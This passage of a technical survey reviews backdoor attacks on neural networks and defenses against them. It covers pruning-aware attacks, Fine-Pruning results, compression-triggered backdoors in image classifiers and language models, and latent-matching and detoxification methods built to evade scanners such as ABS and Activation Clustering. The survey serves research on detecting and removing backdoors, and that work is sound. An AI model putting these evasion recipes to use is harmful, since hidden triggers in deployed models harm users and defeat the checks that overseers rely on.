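This attack works by making clean and triggered inputs share neurons, not by spreading the trigger's effect across many. Liu and colleagues confined both kinds of activity to about 3% of the last convolutional layer in the traffic-sign detector and 15% in the speech recognizer, or about 38 of the 256 neurons in that model's layer. In the face recognizer, about 84% of the layer was dormant on both kinds of input.

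Liu and colleagues suggested two ways in which the same neurons could handle both clean and triggered inputs. The trigger could suppress neurons that clean inputs activate, or the model could respond to how strongly a neuron is active. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 5 on ordinary faces and 50 on faces with the sunglasses. A test for dormant neurons would not flag it, but anyone who knew the trigger would see its high TAC. Pruning it would still make the model worse at recognizing ordinary faces.

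### Why fine-tuning helped

The full defense, which adds fine-tuning on clean data, did much better than pruning alone. It reduced the pruning-aware attack's success rate to 0% for faces and speech, and to 36.6% for traffic signs.

| Task | Attack | No defense | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Face | Pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
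| Speech | Pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Liu and colleagues explained the effect of fine-tuning in terms of gradients. Fine-tuning on clean data can't change dormant neurons, but it can change the neurons that the pruning-aware attack uses for both clean inputs and the trigger, which may disrupt their response to the trigger.

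The traffic-sign results fit this explanation well. Fine-tuning alone barely affected the ordinary backdoor but more than halved the success of the pruning-aware one. The results from the other two tasks fit less well. Fine-tuning completely removed the ordinary face backdoor, even though Liu and colleagues had found its neurons dormant on clean faces. In the speech task, fine-tuning was slightly less effective against the pruning-aware attack than against the ordinary one.

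The speech results also suggest that pruning removed more than the decoy neurons. Fine-tuning alone left the pruning-aware attack at 52% success, while Fine-Pruning, which prunes first, left it at 0%. Deleting only decoys should have made little difference to fine-tuning, because they output zero. The defender prunes until accuracy starts to drop, so pruning probably deleted some of the shared neurons too.

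A nonzero gradient allows clean data to remove a backdoor but doesn't guarantee it. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* reports that ordinary fine-tuning removed backdoors from CIFAR-10 models when the poisoning rate was 10% or more, but usually failed at lower rates. Across four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, the average attack success rate after fine-tuning was still 74%. At the lower rates, the model's features for triggered and clean images were entangled, and fine-tuning did not separate them.

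Liu and colleagues poisoned their data heavily. They added 300 triggered recordings to 3,000 clean ones for the speech backdoor, and a triggered copy of every training image for the traffic-sign backdoor. Their results may therefore overstate how well fine-tuning works on shared neurons in general. Xu and Koffas, who helped develop the Grond attack, later tested Fine-Pruning at a 5% poisoning rate. After Fine-Pruning, a BadNets backdoor still succeeded 72% of the time and a Blended one almost 100%.

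*Temporal Poisoning* leaves the same question open for networks that communicate in pulses. Its pruning test stopped after accuracy fell by 4 points and left out fine-tuning, which was expected to restore accuracy without removing the backdoor. That may be right for a backdoor planted with few poisoned examples, but the 2018 results show that fine-tuning sometimes removes a backdoor from shared neurons.

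### The defender's choice

Liu and colleagues treated the choice of attack and defense as a game. They defined the defender's utility as clean accuracy minus attack success rate, and the attacker's utility as the negative of that. For the speech recognizer, the defender's utilities were:

| Defense | Ordinary attack | Pruning-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.555 | 0.468 |
| Fine-Pruning | 0.968 | 0.986 |

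In this task, the defender scores higher with Fine-Pruning against either attack. An attacker who expects Fine-Pruning does better with the ordinary attack, which leaves the defender with a slightly lower score, so the pruning-aware attack has no advantage. For traffic signs, the same calculation gives the defender a score of 0.585 against the ordinary attack and 0.508 against the pruning-aware one, so the pruning-aware attack worked better there.

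The table leaves out pruning without fine-tuning, the defense that the pruning-aware attack was meant to beat. It also weights a point of clean accuracy and a point of attack success equally, which might not suit someone who uses face recognition to control entry.

Fine-Pruning also seemed to reduce accuracy very little. The largest loss was 0.2 points, and both backdoored traffic-sign detectors improved, from 84.9% to 87.3% and from 82.0% to 87.4%. But such gains can come from the extra training rather than from removing a backdoor. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) applied the same defenses to backdoored image classifiers and to nearly identical ones without a working backdoor. Several defenses based on fine-tuning brought a model to roughly the same accuracy whatever its starting accuracy. The accuracy loss also depended on how much clean data the defender had. Fine-Pruning lowered the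 accuracy of a backdoor-free model by 3.8 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.3 points with all of it.

### Backdoors that pruning switches on

In all these experiments, pruning at worst failed to remove the backdoor or damaged the model. More recent attackers have designed models so that pruning activates the harmful behavior. They exploit the pruning that engineers use for compression, to make models smaller and faster. This kind of pruning usually deletes individual weights, often the smallest ones, and leaves the neurons in place.

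The rules for choosing which weights to prune are public, so an attacker can predict which ones a user will delete. The 2018 attack relied on a similar prediction, but its decoys had no effect on the model's behavior. In the newer attacks, the weights to be deleted cancel out the harmful behavior, so deleting them makes it appear.

Guo, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Until Sparse*, built such an attack for 2:4 sparsity, a format that keeps the two largest of every four consecutive weights and sets the other two to zero. Recent Nvidia chips can run models in this format up to twice as fast. The attacker first trains a backdoor into the weights that will survive, then freezes them and trains only the others until the complete model classifies triggered images correctly. During this second stage, the attacker limits the size of the weights being trained so that the user's software will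 still delete them.

For example, suppose a neuron has four weights, 0.6, 0.6, −0.5 and −0.5, and the trigger raises each of the neuron's inputs by 1. The trigger then raises the neuron's total by only 0.2. If the user deletes the two smaller weights, the same trigger raises it by 1.2.

Guo and colleagues tested two versions of the attack on ten image-classification networks. Before pruning, the trigger worked an average of 3.7% of the time in one version and 4.1% in the other. After pruning, it worked more than 99% of the time in both, with no loss of clean accuracy. Some pruning software first reorders the weights so that more of the large ones survive. Reordering lowered the average success rate of an earlier attack of this type from 99.4% to 67.9%, because the software no longer deleted the weights that the attacker expected it to. The stricter of the two new versions caps the weights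 so tightly that reordering makes no difference, and its success rate stayed at 99.9%.

Neural Cleanse did not flag the target class in any of the unpruned models tested, and ABS never listed it among its top three candidates. Guo and colleagues also pruned the models with CLP, but the backdoor still appeared after 2:4 pruning, with a success rate of at least 96.9%. These defenses were run on models in which the trigger did almost nothing, so their failure doesn't show that they would miss the backdoor in the compressed model. After the compressed models were fine-tuned on clean data, the trigger still worked at least 99.7% of the time.

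### The same attack on language models

In *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025), Egashira, Staab and colleagues applied this idea to language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Pruning alone turns on the bad behavior in their models, so the input needs no trigger. They targeted the three pruning methods in vLLM, a popular program for running language models. One of these, Wanda, scores each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of the input it receives, then deletes the lowest-scoring weights.

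The attacker computes these scores in advance and trains the harmful behavior into the top-scoring half of the weights. They then retrain the model to behave normally, changing only the lowest-scoring 1% to 5%. The repair has to be this small so that the user's pruning removes nearly all of it. In most cases, pruning deleted more than 99% of the repaired weights, even when the user used a different pruning method or scored the weights on different text.

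Egashira and colleagues trained models to answer harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, or mention McDonald's in unrelated answers. The table gives the range of success rates across the three models in their main results.

| Behavior | Before pruning | After Wanda removes 50% | After SparseGPT removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 2–9% | 81–93% | 36–89% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 1–2% | 97–98% | 68–99% |
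| Mentions McDonald's | 0–1% | 97–100% | 34–62% |

The attack was weaker against SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the deleted ones and so may restore part of the repair. After SparseGPT pruned one model in the 2:4 format, the model mentioned McDonald's in only 4.7% of its answers.

No defense worked reliably. Scoring the weights on harmful requests paired with refusals reduced harmful answers to below 4% with SparseGPT but made little difference with Wanda. Fine-tuning a pruned model on general instructions didn't help. When Egashira and colleagues mixed in examples of refusals, harmful answers almost disappeared after five training steps. But to choose such examples, a user would have to know which behavior to correct.

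### What this means for pruning as a safety step

Very light pruning may be safe from this kind of attack. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, showed that pruning can change a model's answer to an input only if

γ ≤ √2 · *L* · ‖Δθ‖

Here γ is the gap between the scores of the correct class and the runner-up, *L* is the most that the scores can change per unit of change in the weights, and ‖Δθ‖ is the size of the change that pruning makes to the weights. For one image, γ was 2.55. Deleting 10% of the weights gave a right-hand side of 1.61, too small to change the answer. The answer changed when 17% were deleted. The guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate of *L*, which was made near the model's current weights, and it covers one image at a time. It also offers little help to users who compress models by deleting half of the weights.

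Avoiding pruning isn't enough either, because other forms of compression can activate a backdoor. Evans and Tanner trained an image classifier whose backdoor appeared when they replaced the weights of its last layer with a simpler approximation. The attack success rate rose from 10% (about the share of test images already in the target class) to 98%.

None of these attacks targets Fine-Pruning, which deletes whole neurons, but in principle an attacker could adapt the decoy neurons of 2018 to do so. A decoy would be among the first neurons pruned if it were dormant on clean inputs. If the trigger activated the decoy and the decoy canceled the backdoor, pruning the decoy would switch the backdoor on. Guo and colleagues advise users to check for backdoors after compression and any fine-tuning, on the version of the model they will use. The same advice makes sense for a model pruned as a defense.

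## Adversarial embedding: making triggered and clean activations look alike

The pruning-aware attack of 2018 could leave a large gap between a neuron's clean and triggered activations, because the defender never saw the triggered ones. In 2019, Tan and Shokri tried to close that gap. Their method, adversarial embedding, adds a term to the training loss that penalizes differences between the model's latent representations of clean and triggered inputs. They built a targeted version against one pruning rule and a general version against any defense that examines the chosen layer.

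### Scaling down the neurons a defense would prune

The targeted version exploits the pruning rule of Neural Cleanse. Let *c*ₙ be the average activation of neuron *n* on clean inputs and *b*ₙ its average on triggered ones. The defense prunes the neurons with the largest |*c*ₙ − *b*ₙ| first. If the attacker multiplies the neuron's activation by a number *k* between 0 and 1, then

|*k* · *c*ₙ − *k* · *b*ₙ| = *k* · |*c*ₙ − *b*ₙ| ≤ |*c*ₙ − *b*ₙ|

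A small enough *k* therefore puts the neuron at the bottom of the list. A neuron that averages 1 on clean inputs and 50 on triggered ones has a difference of 49. With *k* = 0.00001, the value that Tan and Shokri used for one of their traffic-sign models, the difference falls to 0.00049.

The attacker starts by training an ordinary backdoored model, with weights θ, and running the pruning defense on it. Tan and Shokri pruned until clean accuracy had fallen by 8% and took the pruned neurons as the set of backdoor neurons, *N*. They then trained new weights θ′ to minimize

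*L*(*f*(*x*; θ′), *y*) + λ · *L*ᵣₑₚ(*z*(*x*; θ′), *z*ᵗᵃʳᵍᵉᵗ(*x*))

*L* is the classification loss, *f*(*x*; θ′) is the new model's prediction for input *x*, and *y* is the label the attacker wants, which is the target class if *x* contains the trigger. *z*(*x*; θ′) is the new model's latent representation of *x*. *L*ᵣₑₚ is the mean squared difference between that representation and the desired one, *z*ᵗᵃʳᵍᵉᵗ(*x*), and λ sets the weight of *L*ᵣₑₚ in the total. The desired activation of each neuron is the same as in the first model, except that for neurons in *N* it is multiplied by *k*.

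The loss damps the trigger's signal and discourages the model from moving it to other neurons, since those also have to keep their old activations on triggered inputs. The later layers then have to amplify the weakened signal. The model needn't reach *k* exactly, because the squared penalty for a small error is tiny. A neuron that settles at 0.01 when it should be almost zero adds only about 0.0001 to the sum of squares.

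Because the scaling also applies to clean inputs, the trigger's relative effect on the neuron is as large as before, as in the toy example of damping. A defender who ranks neurons by relative change would therefore find it. A neuron with a clean average of 0.00001 also looks dormant, so Fine-Pruning should remove it early. Tan and Shokri tested only Neural Cleanse's pruning rule, so their results don't show whether the targeted version survives Fine-Pruning.

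### Training against a discriminator

The general version does not single out any neurons. The attacker divides the model into two parts: *H*, the layers up to the latent representation, and *C*, the layers that turn this representation into a class. A second network, the discriminator *D*, receives *H*(*x*) and estimates whether *x* contains the trigger. *D* learns by minimizing

*L*_D(*D*(*H*(*x*)), *B*(*x*))

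where *B*(*x*) is 1 for triggered inputs and 0 for clean ones, and *L*_D is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far estimated probabilities are from the right answers. Meanwhile, the classifier learns by minimizing

*L*(*C*(*H*(*x*)), *y*) − λ · *L*_D(*D*(*H*(*x*)), *B*(*x*))

The minus sign means that the classifier lowers its loss by producing representations on which *D* does badly. The two networks train together, so *D* keeps learning to detect whatever differences remain. Tan and Shokri used a small three-layer discriminator and set λ between 10 and 50, depending on the model and dataset.

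The penalty compares triggered inputs with clean inputs of every class, so a model with a working backdoor cannot fully satisfy it. *C* receives only the latent representation, so if clean and triggered representations had exactly the same distribution, *C* would assign both to the target class equally often, about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. A working backdoor needs the representations of triggered inputs to resemble those of clean inputs from the target class. Later attackers used this narrower comparison in the loss.

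### Results against pruning

Tan and Shokri used DenseNet and VGG networks and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They put a white 4-by-4-pixel square in the corner of 5% of the training images. In the pruning tests, they gave the defense the real trigger, so the defense's success didn't depend on reconstructing it.

Even with that advantage, pruning failed against the unmodified backdoor in two of the four settings, DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and VGG on GTSRB. In the VGG model, clean accuracy fell below 40% before the backdoor disappeared. Tan and Shokri left both settings out of their pruning comparison. These failures are a reason for caution about the rest of the evidence, because a plain patch backdoor could survive this defense without any attempt to hide it.

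Tan and Shokri showed results for the targeted version with DenseNet on GTSRB. Pruning removed the ordinary backdoor but lowered accuracy by about 8%. When pruning was used against the targeted version, accuracy collapsed and the attack success rate rose. They attribute this to the defense deleting clean neurons, which made the damped signal relatively stronger.

Xia, Niu and colleagues (2021) offer a different explanation in *Enhancing Backdoor Attacks with Multi-Level MMD Regularization*. When they pruned an ordinary backdoored model, attack success fall and then rose again. They suggested that backdoor training may leave a bias toward the target class, which determines the model's output once pruning has destroyed everything else it learned. A badly damaged model that assigns every image to the target class would have a 100% attack success rate. Measuring how often the pruned model assigns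 clean images to the target class would distinguish the two explanations.

Tan and Shokri tested the general version against pruning in one setting, VGG on CIFAR-10. Pruning removed the ordinary backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy. After adversarial embedding, the defender could still remove the backdoor completely, but doing so reduced accuracy to 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing. They judged the general version noticeably less robust to pruning than the targeted one. It also needed 1,000 epochs of training to evade pruning, but only 30 to evade the data filters described next.

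### Results against data filters

The other two defenses clean a training set instead of repairing a model. The defender passes the training images through a model, examines the latent representations of the images under each label, removes the suspicious images, and trains a new model on the rest.

One of these filters, spectral signatures, finds the direction in which a class's representations vary most and removes the images farthest along it. The other, Activation Clustering, splits each class into two groups. Tan and Shokri scored the split with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when clean and poisoned images are perfectly separated and about 0 when the split is random. They then removed the group with more poisoned images, simulating a defender who always chooses correctly.

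| Setting | Poisoned images left by spectral signatures: ordinary → embedded | Attack success after retraining | Rand index in Activation Clustering: ordinary → embedded | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 37 → 1,406 of 2,241 | 1.1% → 97.3% | 0.979 → 0.182 | 1.7% → 76.4% |
| DenseNet, GTSRB | 27 → 1,263 of 1,844 | 0.0% → 89.9% | 0.997 → 0.271 | 0.0% → 91.4% |
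| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 54 → 1,050 of 2,241 | 1.5% → 97.3% | 0.998 → 0.0006 | 1.9% → 96.2% |
| VGG, GTSRB | 11 → 1,004 of 1,844 | 0.3% → 90.3% | 0.997 → 0.642 | 1.1% → 74.3% |

The spectral filter did about as well as random removal on CIFAR-10 and worse on GTSRB. It removes 1.5 times as many images as the attacker poisoned, or about 47% of the target class on CIFAR-10 and 69% on GTSRB. Removing that many at random would have left about 53% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and 31% on GTSRB. The filter left 63% and 47% in the two CIFAR-10 models, and 68% and 54% in the two GTSRB models. On GTSRB, the poisoned traffic signs therefore looked more typical of the target class than the clean ones did.

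Activation Clustering did not fail in every case, since its two groups still matched the clean and poisoned images fairly well for VGG on GTSRB (an index of 0.642).

The success rates after retraining are limited evidence about adversarial embedding. The defender trains the new model in the ordinary way, without a discriminator, so the new backdoor has no special protection. The rates mainly show that about a thousand remaining poisoned images are enough to plant the backdoor again. The scenario is also odd for an attacker who controls training, since someone who hands over a finished model has no reason to include the poisoned data.

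### Matching the distributions directly

Later attackers replaced the discriminator with an explicit measure of distance between the two sets of representations. Doan, Lao and Li (2021), in *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification*, also made the trigger itself trainable. In their attack, Wasserstein Backdoor, a generator network *g* produces a faint noise pattern for each image, and the triggered image is *T*(*x*) = *x* + *g*(*x*), with a limit of 0.01 on the change to any pixel value. The classifier minimizes

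α · *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + β · *L*(*f*(*T*(*x*)), *t*)

where *t* is the target class and α and β, both 0.5, balance clean accuracy against attack success. The generator minimizes

*L*(*f*(*T*(*x*)), *t*) + *R*

where *R* is the distance between the clean and triggered representations in the penultimate layer. The distance appears only in the generator's loss, so the attacker hides the backdoor by shaping the trigger to suit the model. Tan and Shokri fixed the trigger and shaped the model.

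Measuring the distance between two clouds of points in a space of 512 dimensions is expensive, but in one dimension it is easy: sort both sets of values and compare those of equal rank. Doan and colleagues therefore project the representations onto one line per class, using the weights that the last layer gives that class. They calculate

*R* = √(average over classes *c* of *W*(*c*)²)

where *W*(*c*) is the one-dimensional distance, called the Wasserstein distance, along the line for class *c*.

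The paper includes a theorem that *R* is zero only when the two distributions are identical, but this can't hold in general. On CIFAR-10, *R* compares the distributions along only ten lines in a 512-dimensional space, so two sets of representations that differ only at right angles to all ten would have a distance of zero. The penalty covers differences that affect the model's output but ignores others that a defender might detect.

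The triggered and clean activations matched closely enough to defeat clustering. The adjusted Rand index was between 0.0002 and 0.101 in the four settings that Tan and Shokri had used, lower than theirs in each one. The attack succeeded about 99% of the time, with 94% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Doan and colleagues compared their success rates with lower ones for adversarial embedding, such as 76.4% for DenseNet on CIFAR-10. That comparison is unfair because Tan and Shokri measured the 76.4% after the defender had filtered the data and retrained.

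The representations were still not identical. Doan and colleagues measured a normalized distance of 0.027 between two random sets of clean CIFAR-10 images. The distance between clean images and images triggered by their own attack was 0.084, compared with 0.253 for WaNet, which isn't designed to match representations.

They also ran the pruning step of Fine-Pruning, which Tan and Shokri's paper did not test. As they deleted dormant neurons, attack success never fell much faster than clean accuracy. A trigger that produces the normal features of the target class would have this effect even if it weren't spread across many neurons, because clean images also activate the neurons those features use.

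Several other attacks constrain latent representations in similar ways. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DEFEAT*, combined such a constraint with imperceptible triggers. Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*, entangled the features of triggered and clean images using a trigger that alters less than 1% of the pixels. The match can be quite loose. *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024) reports an adjusted Rand index of 0.48 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.74 for BadNets and 0.99 for WaNet.

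### Other layers

A network computes each layer's activations from those of the layer before, so if clean and triggered inputs have identical distributions at one layer, they also have identical distributions at every later layer. They can still differ at earlier layers. For example, a triggered input might be a photograph of a cat with a small white square on it, while the clean images of the target class show airplanes. Somewhere between the input and the matched layer, the network has to give the cat photograph activations like those of an airplane image, and a defender can look for the change in those layers.

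Xia and colleagues tested this by training backdoored models with a penalty on either the last hidden layer alone or three layers at different depths. Their measure, maximum mean discrepancy or MMD, compares how similar the representations are within each group with how similar they are across the groups. The loss was

clean loss + backdoor loss + λ · (average over the chosen layers of MMD²)

The MMD term compared triggered inputs only with clean inputs of the target class, which avoids the conflict in Tan and Shokri's objective.

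Matching triggered and clean activations in the last layer alone left them as distinguishable as before, or slightly more so, in the earliest of the three layers. Three detectors could still pick out triggered inputs there, with F1 scores of 0.962 for Activation Clustering, 0.985 for spectral signatures and 0.867 for a third method. F1 combines the share of triggered inputs caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Xia and colleagues concluded that neither Tan and Shokri's approach nor Doan and colleagues' is enough to escape detection, but they tested their own single-layer penalty, not either attack.

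Matching all three layers worked much better. Activation Clustering's scores on CIFAR-10 dropped from at least 0.979 to between 0.546 and 0.645. Half of the test inputs contained the trigger, so a detector that flagged every input would have scored 0.667. The penalty reduced average clean accuracy only from 90.7% to 90.2% and attack success only from 99.3% to 99.2%.

Neural Cleanse could still reconstruct patch triggers from these models, because its search doesn't examine the hidden layers. When Xia and colleagues pruned neurons using the real trigger, the results were mixed. In most of the models trained on face photographs, clean accuracy collapsed along with attack success, so pruning could no longer remove the backdoor without ruining the model.

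### Adap-Blend: the same goal with poisoned data alone

All of these attackers add a term to the training loss, which an attacker who can only poison the data can't do. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tried to get a similar effect through the data. They reasoned that triggered images form a separate cluster because the model learns a response to the trigger strong enough to outweigh everything else in the image.

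Their attack, Adap-Blend, keeps the faint picture of the Blended attack as its trigger and makes two changes:

- Only half of the altered images get the target label. The other half, which Qi and colleagues call regularization samples, contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. A model that treated the trigger as decisive would get these wrong, so it has to weigh the trigger against the rest of the image.
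- The trigger is weaker in training than in use. The attacker cuts the picture into 16 pieces, mixes a random half of them into each training image at 15% opacity, and later activates the backdoor with the whole picture at 20%. The stronger trigger makes up for the caution that the regularization samples teach, and the varied pieces keep the poisoned images from clustering.

For Adap-Blend, Qi and colleagues altered 300 CIFAR-10 images, or 0.6% of the training set, mislabeling 150 and keeping the correct labels on the rest. The attack succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the plain Blended attack with 150 poisoned images. SPECTRE, the strongest filter they tried, removed 96.4% of the plain attack's poisoned images but only 6.9% of Adap-Blend's mislabeled ones. After filtering and retraining, the plain attack succeeded 5.7% of the time and Adap-Blend 69.0%.

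Both changes were necessary. Without the regularization samples, SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poisoned images, and without the weaker, varied triggers, attack success dropped to 52.1% even with no defense applied. Adding more regularization samples made the attack harder to detect but less effective. With 450 of them, SPECTRE removed none of the poisoned images, but the attack succeeded only 56.5% of the time.

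The clean and poisoned representations matched less closely than when the attacker controls training. A linear classifier given the true labels could still find a difference between them. They also began to separate more clearly at around 1,000 mislabeled images, because the trigger then became so regular a pattern that the model relied on it heavily.

In the one pruning test Qi and colleagues ran, Adap-Blend succeeded 77.5% of the time after Fine-Pruning and the plain Blended attack 78.1%. Pruning did not reduce Adap-Blend's success rate, while the plain attack's fell 11 points. The two ended up nearly equal because Adap-Blend had started lower. Accuracy fell to 76.9% in the Adap-Blend model and 81.1% in the Blended model.

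### The 2025 retest

Xu, Koffas and their coauthors later tested Adap-Blend against a much wider set of defenses, using ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. The table also includes their results for the plain Blended attack. The BTI-DBF(U) defense reconstructs a trigger and then retrains the model to ignore it.

| Defense | Adap-Blend: clean accuracy | Adap-Blend: attack success | Blended: attack success |
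|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Fine-Pruning | 92.1% | 95.5% | 100% |
| ANP | 86.5% | 67.7% | 0.3% |
| CLP | 92.5% | 99.6% | 0.5% |
| RNP | 78.6% | 1.6% | 58.0% |
| Fine-tuning only | 92.4% | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| FT-SAM | 91.2% | 22.4% | 1.7% |
| I-BAU | 85.4% | 37.3% | 8.8% |
| FST | 90.9% | 1.2% | 100% |
| BTI-DBF(U) | 89.2% | 7.1% | 100% |

Adap-Blend held up well against pruning in three cases out of four. CLP barely changed accuracy or attack success, which means the backdoor did not depend on channels with outlying weights. ANP lowered accuracy by six points, but the attack still worked two thirds of the time. RNP removed the backdoor but lowered accuracy by 14 points. Part of that loss may come from RNP's settings, since it also lowered the accuracy of a BadNets model by nine points.

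Two differences from the original experiment make the result harder to interpret. Xu and Koffas poisoned 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images, well beyond the point at which Qi and colleagues had seen the disguise start to fail. The retest is therefore a poor guide to how a lightly poisoned Adap-Blend model would fare. They also used random noise as the trigger for the plain Blended attack and a cartoon picture for Adap-Blend, so the picture may account for some of the gap between the two columns.

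The FST result is the hardest to explain with the theory. FST supposedly works when backdoor features are separate from normal ones, and Adap-Blend is designed to mix them. Yet FST nearly eliminated Adap-Blend and did nothing to the plain Blended attack. Either the heavy poisoning had separated the features again, or separability in the latent space poorly predicts which backdoors FST can remove.

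### From activations to weights

The trigger can change a neuron's activation substantially even when triggered and clean representations match. Suppose a neuron averages 10 on airplanes and 0 on cats, and airplanes are the target class. On a photograph of a cat, a perfectly disguised trigger raises the neuron from 0 to 10, so the activation looks like that of any other airplane. The distribution within the airplane class hasn't changed, but the neuron's TAC is high. Pruning the neuron would hurt the recognition of airplanes, so the backdoor is protected there because it shares the neuron with the clean task. How widely the backdoor is spread depends on how many neurons the model normally uses for airplanes.

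The attacker doesn't get this protection in earlier layers. A single channel there could detect the white square and pass the signal to later layers, which would turn it into airplane features. The representations in the penultimate layer would match, but a defender who found that channel could still remove the backdoor by pruning it. The loss also doesn't limit the size of the channel's weights, so CLP might find it.

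Xu and Koffas tested SSDT, a training-control attack whose loss obscures the difference between normal and triggered inputs. They did not test adversarial embedding or Wasserstein Backdoor, which are also training-control attacks. SSDT succeeded 90.3% of the time without a defense. Fine-Pruning, ANP, CLP and RNP each cut that to 3.3% or less, and clean accuracy stayed above 93%. Xu and Koffas also used TAC to prune models backdoored by ten attacks, and each time found a threshold that removed the backdoor and kept accuracy high. The neurons carrying those backdoors could therefore be separated from the ones the models needed for clean images.

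## Deep feature space trojans and the evasion of ABS

Even when clean and triggered representations match in one layer, a single channel in an earlier layer can still detect the trigger. The deep feature space trojan (DFST) is a backdoor, or "trojan", attack that targets such channels directly. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*. They find the neurons that respond most to the trigger, generate images that excite only those neurons, and retrain the model to classify the images correctly. Three of the four researchers had helped build ABS, and the team designed DFST to evade scanners like it.

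### Why ABS catches ordinary backdoors

A model tends to learn the simplest feature that predicts the attacker's label. If every poisoned image contains a yellow square, a few neurons that detect yellow squares can be enough. ABS can find these neurons because raising the activation of any one of them pushes the model toward the target class.

Liu, Lee and colleagues found an average of two to eight compromised neurons per model, depending on the dataset and architecture, and could rebuild a working trigger from any one of them. In one group of CIFAR-10 models, the rebuilt triggers increased a compromised neuron's activation by 102 times its original value, compared with 7.6 times for suspect neurons that turned out to be harmless.

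ABS also detected backdoors whose triggers were Instagram filters, which change the whole image. To reconstruct a filter, ABS fits a single layer of weights to each pixel and to the largest, smallest and average values around it. The reconstructed filters triggered the backdoor on at least 90% of images.

Liu, Lee and colleagues expected ABS to struggle with triggers made by complex generative networks, which a single layer can't imitate, and with backdoors that need several neurons to act together. Their own adaptive attacks tested only the second possibility, and ABS detected all of them. None of the added training penalties stopped a model from learning a simple feature.

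They also tried rebuilding triggers from all of a model's compromised neurons at once, in 15 models with patch triggers. These triggers looked no better than those rebuilt from one neuron. But one neuron was already enough in these models, so the finding may not carry over to backdoors that need several.

### A sunset as the trigger

A DFST attacker controls the model's training and begins by training a CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two kinds of image without matched pairs. One network makes ordinary training images look like photographs taken at sunset, and a second turns them back. Two more networks learn to distinguish generated images from real ones. The training loss also penalizes differences between an original image and the result of translating it and then turning it back.

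Cheng and colleagues trained this system on 250 sunset photographs and 10% of the images in each class. The network that adds the sunset look then serves as the trigger, and the attacker keeps it secret.

The trigger changes every image differently, so a defender has no fixed pattern to recover. The changes are also large enough that clean CIFAR-10 classifiers, which were 91% to 93% accurate on ordinary images, correctly classified only 55% to 61% of the sunset versions. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of sunset-style images in the training data.

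The attacker adds sunset images with the target label to the training set and trains the model until the backdoor works. For CIFAR-10, the added images amounted to 2% of the original training set. At this stage the model may have learned much less than the whole style. In one example, it responded to a purplish tint, so an ordinary color filter that added this tint also activated the backdoor, and ABS could reconstruct an equivalent filter.

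### Controlled detoxification

To remove such shortcuts, the attacker repeats a cycle that Cheng and colleagues call controlled detoxification:

1. They find the compromised neurons by comparing activations on clean images and on sunset versions of the same images.
2. They train a small network, the feature injector, to alter clean images so that they excite those neurons.
3. They add the altered images to the training set with their correct labels. On CIFAR-10, this meant 50 images per class in each round.
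4. They retrain the model and start again. They stop when the injector can no longer find a feature that works, or when they run out of computing time.

The test for a compromised neuron has two conditions. Let *c* be the neuron's activation on a clean image, *b* its activation on the triggered version, and *M* the largest clean activation in its layer. The neuron is compromised if

*b* − *c* > λ · *M*  and  *b* − *c* > γ · *c*

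where the attacker chooses λ and γ. The first condition requires the increase to be large by the standards of the layer. This excludes neurons whose activation has multiplied only because it started near zero. The second requires the increase to be large compared with the neuron's own clean activation. In a convolutional layer, the attacker adds up all the values in a channel before comparing them. The test counts only increases, so it misses any neuron that the trigger suppresses.

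The injector's loss has four parts, which push it to:

- raise the compromised neuron's activation as far as possible
- leave the other neurons in the layer as they were on the clean image
- keep the altered image looking similar to the original
- make the model output the target class.

The first three also appear in the search that ABS uses to reconstruct a filter. In effect, the attacker runs a stronger version of ABS on their own model, then retrains the model to remove whatever the search finds. The search is stronger because the injector is a network of several layers, while ABS fits only one.

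The correct labels have a similar purpose to those in Adap-Blend, where the attacker kept the correct labels on some images containing the real trigger. In DFST, the correctly labeled images contain only a crude substitute for the trigger. For example, a purplish picture of a cat labeled "cat" teaches the model that a purple tint isn't enough to predict the target class.

Cheng and colleagues made the injector slightly simpler than the network that produces the trigger. If the injector could reproduce the full sunset style, training on its correctly labeled images would make the model ignore the trigger itself. But detoxification removes only the features that the injector can find, so a defender with a more capable network might find one that the attacker missed.

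In the example with the purplish tint, the first two rounds produced mainly color filters, and the third produced a subtler change. On one consumer graphics card, training the CycleGAN took about five hours, the initial poisoning took 15 to 90 minutes, and detoxification took one to two and a half hours.

### What changed inside the models

Cheng and colleagues counted the compromised neurons after each round in six models, which covered three architectures, each trained on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs. They published the counts for one traffic-sign model and described the others as similar. The counts fell from round to round, especially in the early layers.

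They also trained an injector on each compromised neuron separately, and counted the neuron as usable if its injector could produce a trigger about as effective as the real one. The number of usable neurons fell faster than the number of compromised ones.

In its general description of the method, the paper says that repeated detoxification leaves the trigger "represented by a larger set of neurons", each of which behaves more like the rest. This can be true even though the count falls, because the test counts only neurons that cross a threshold.

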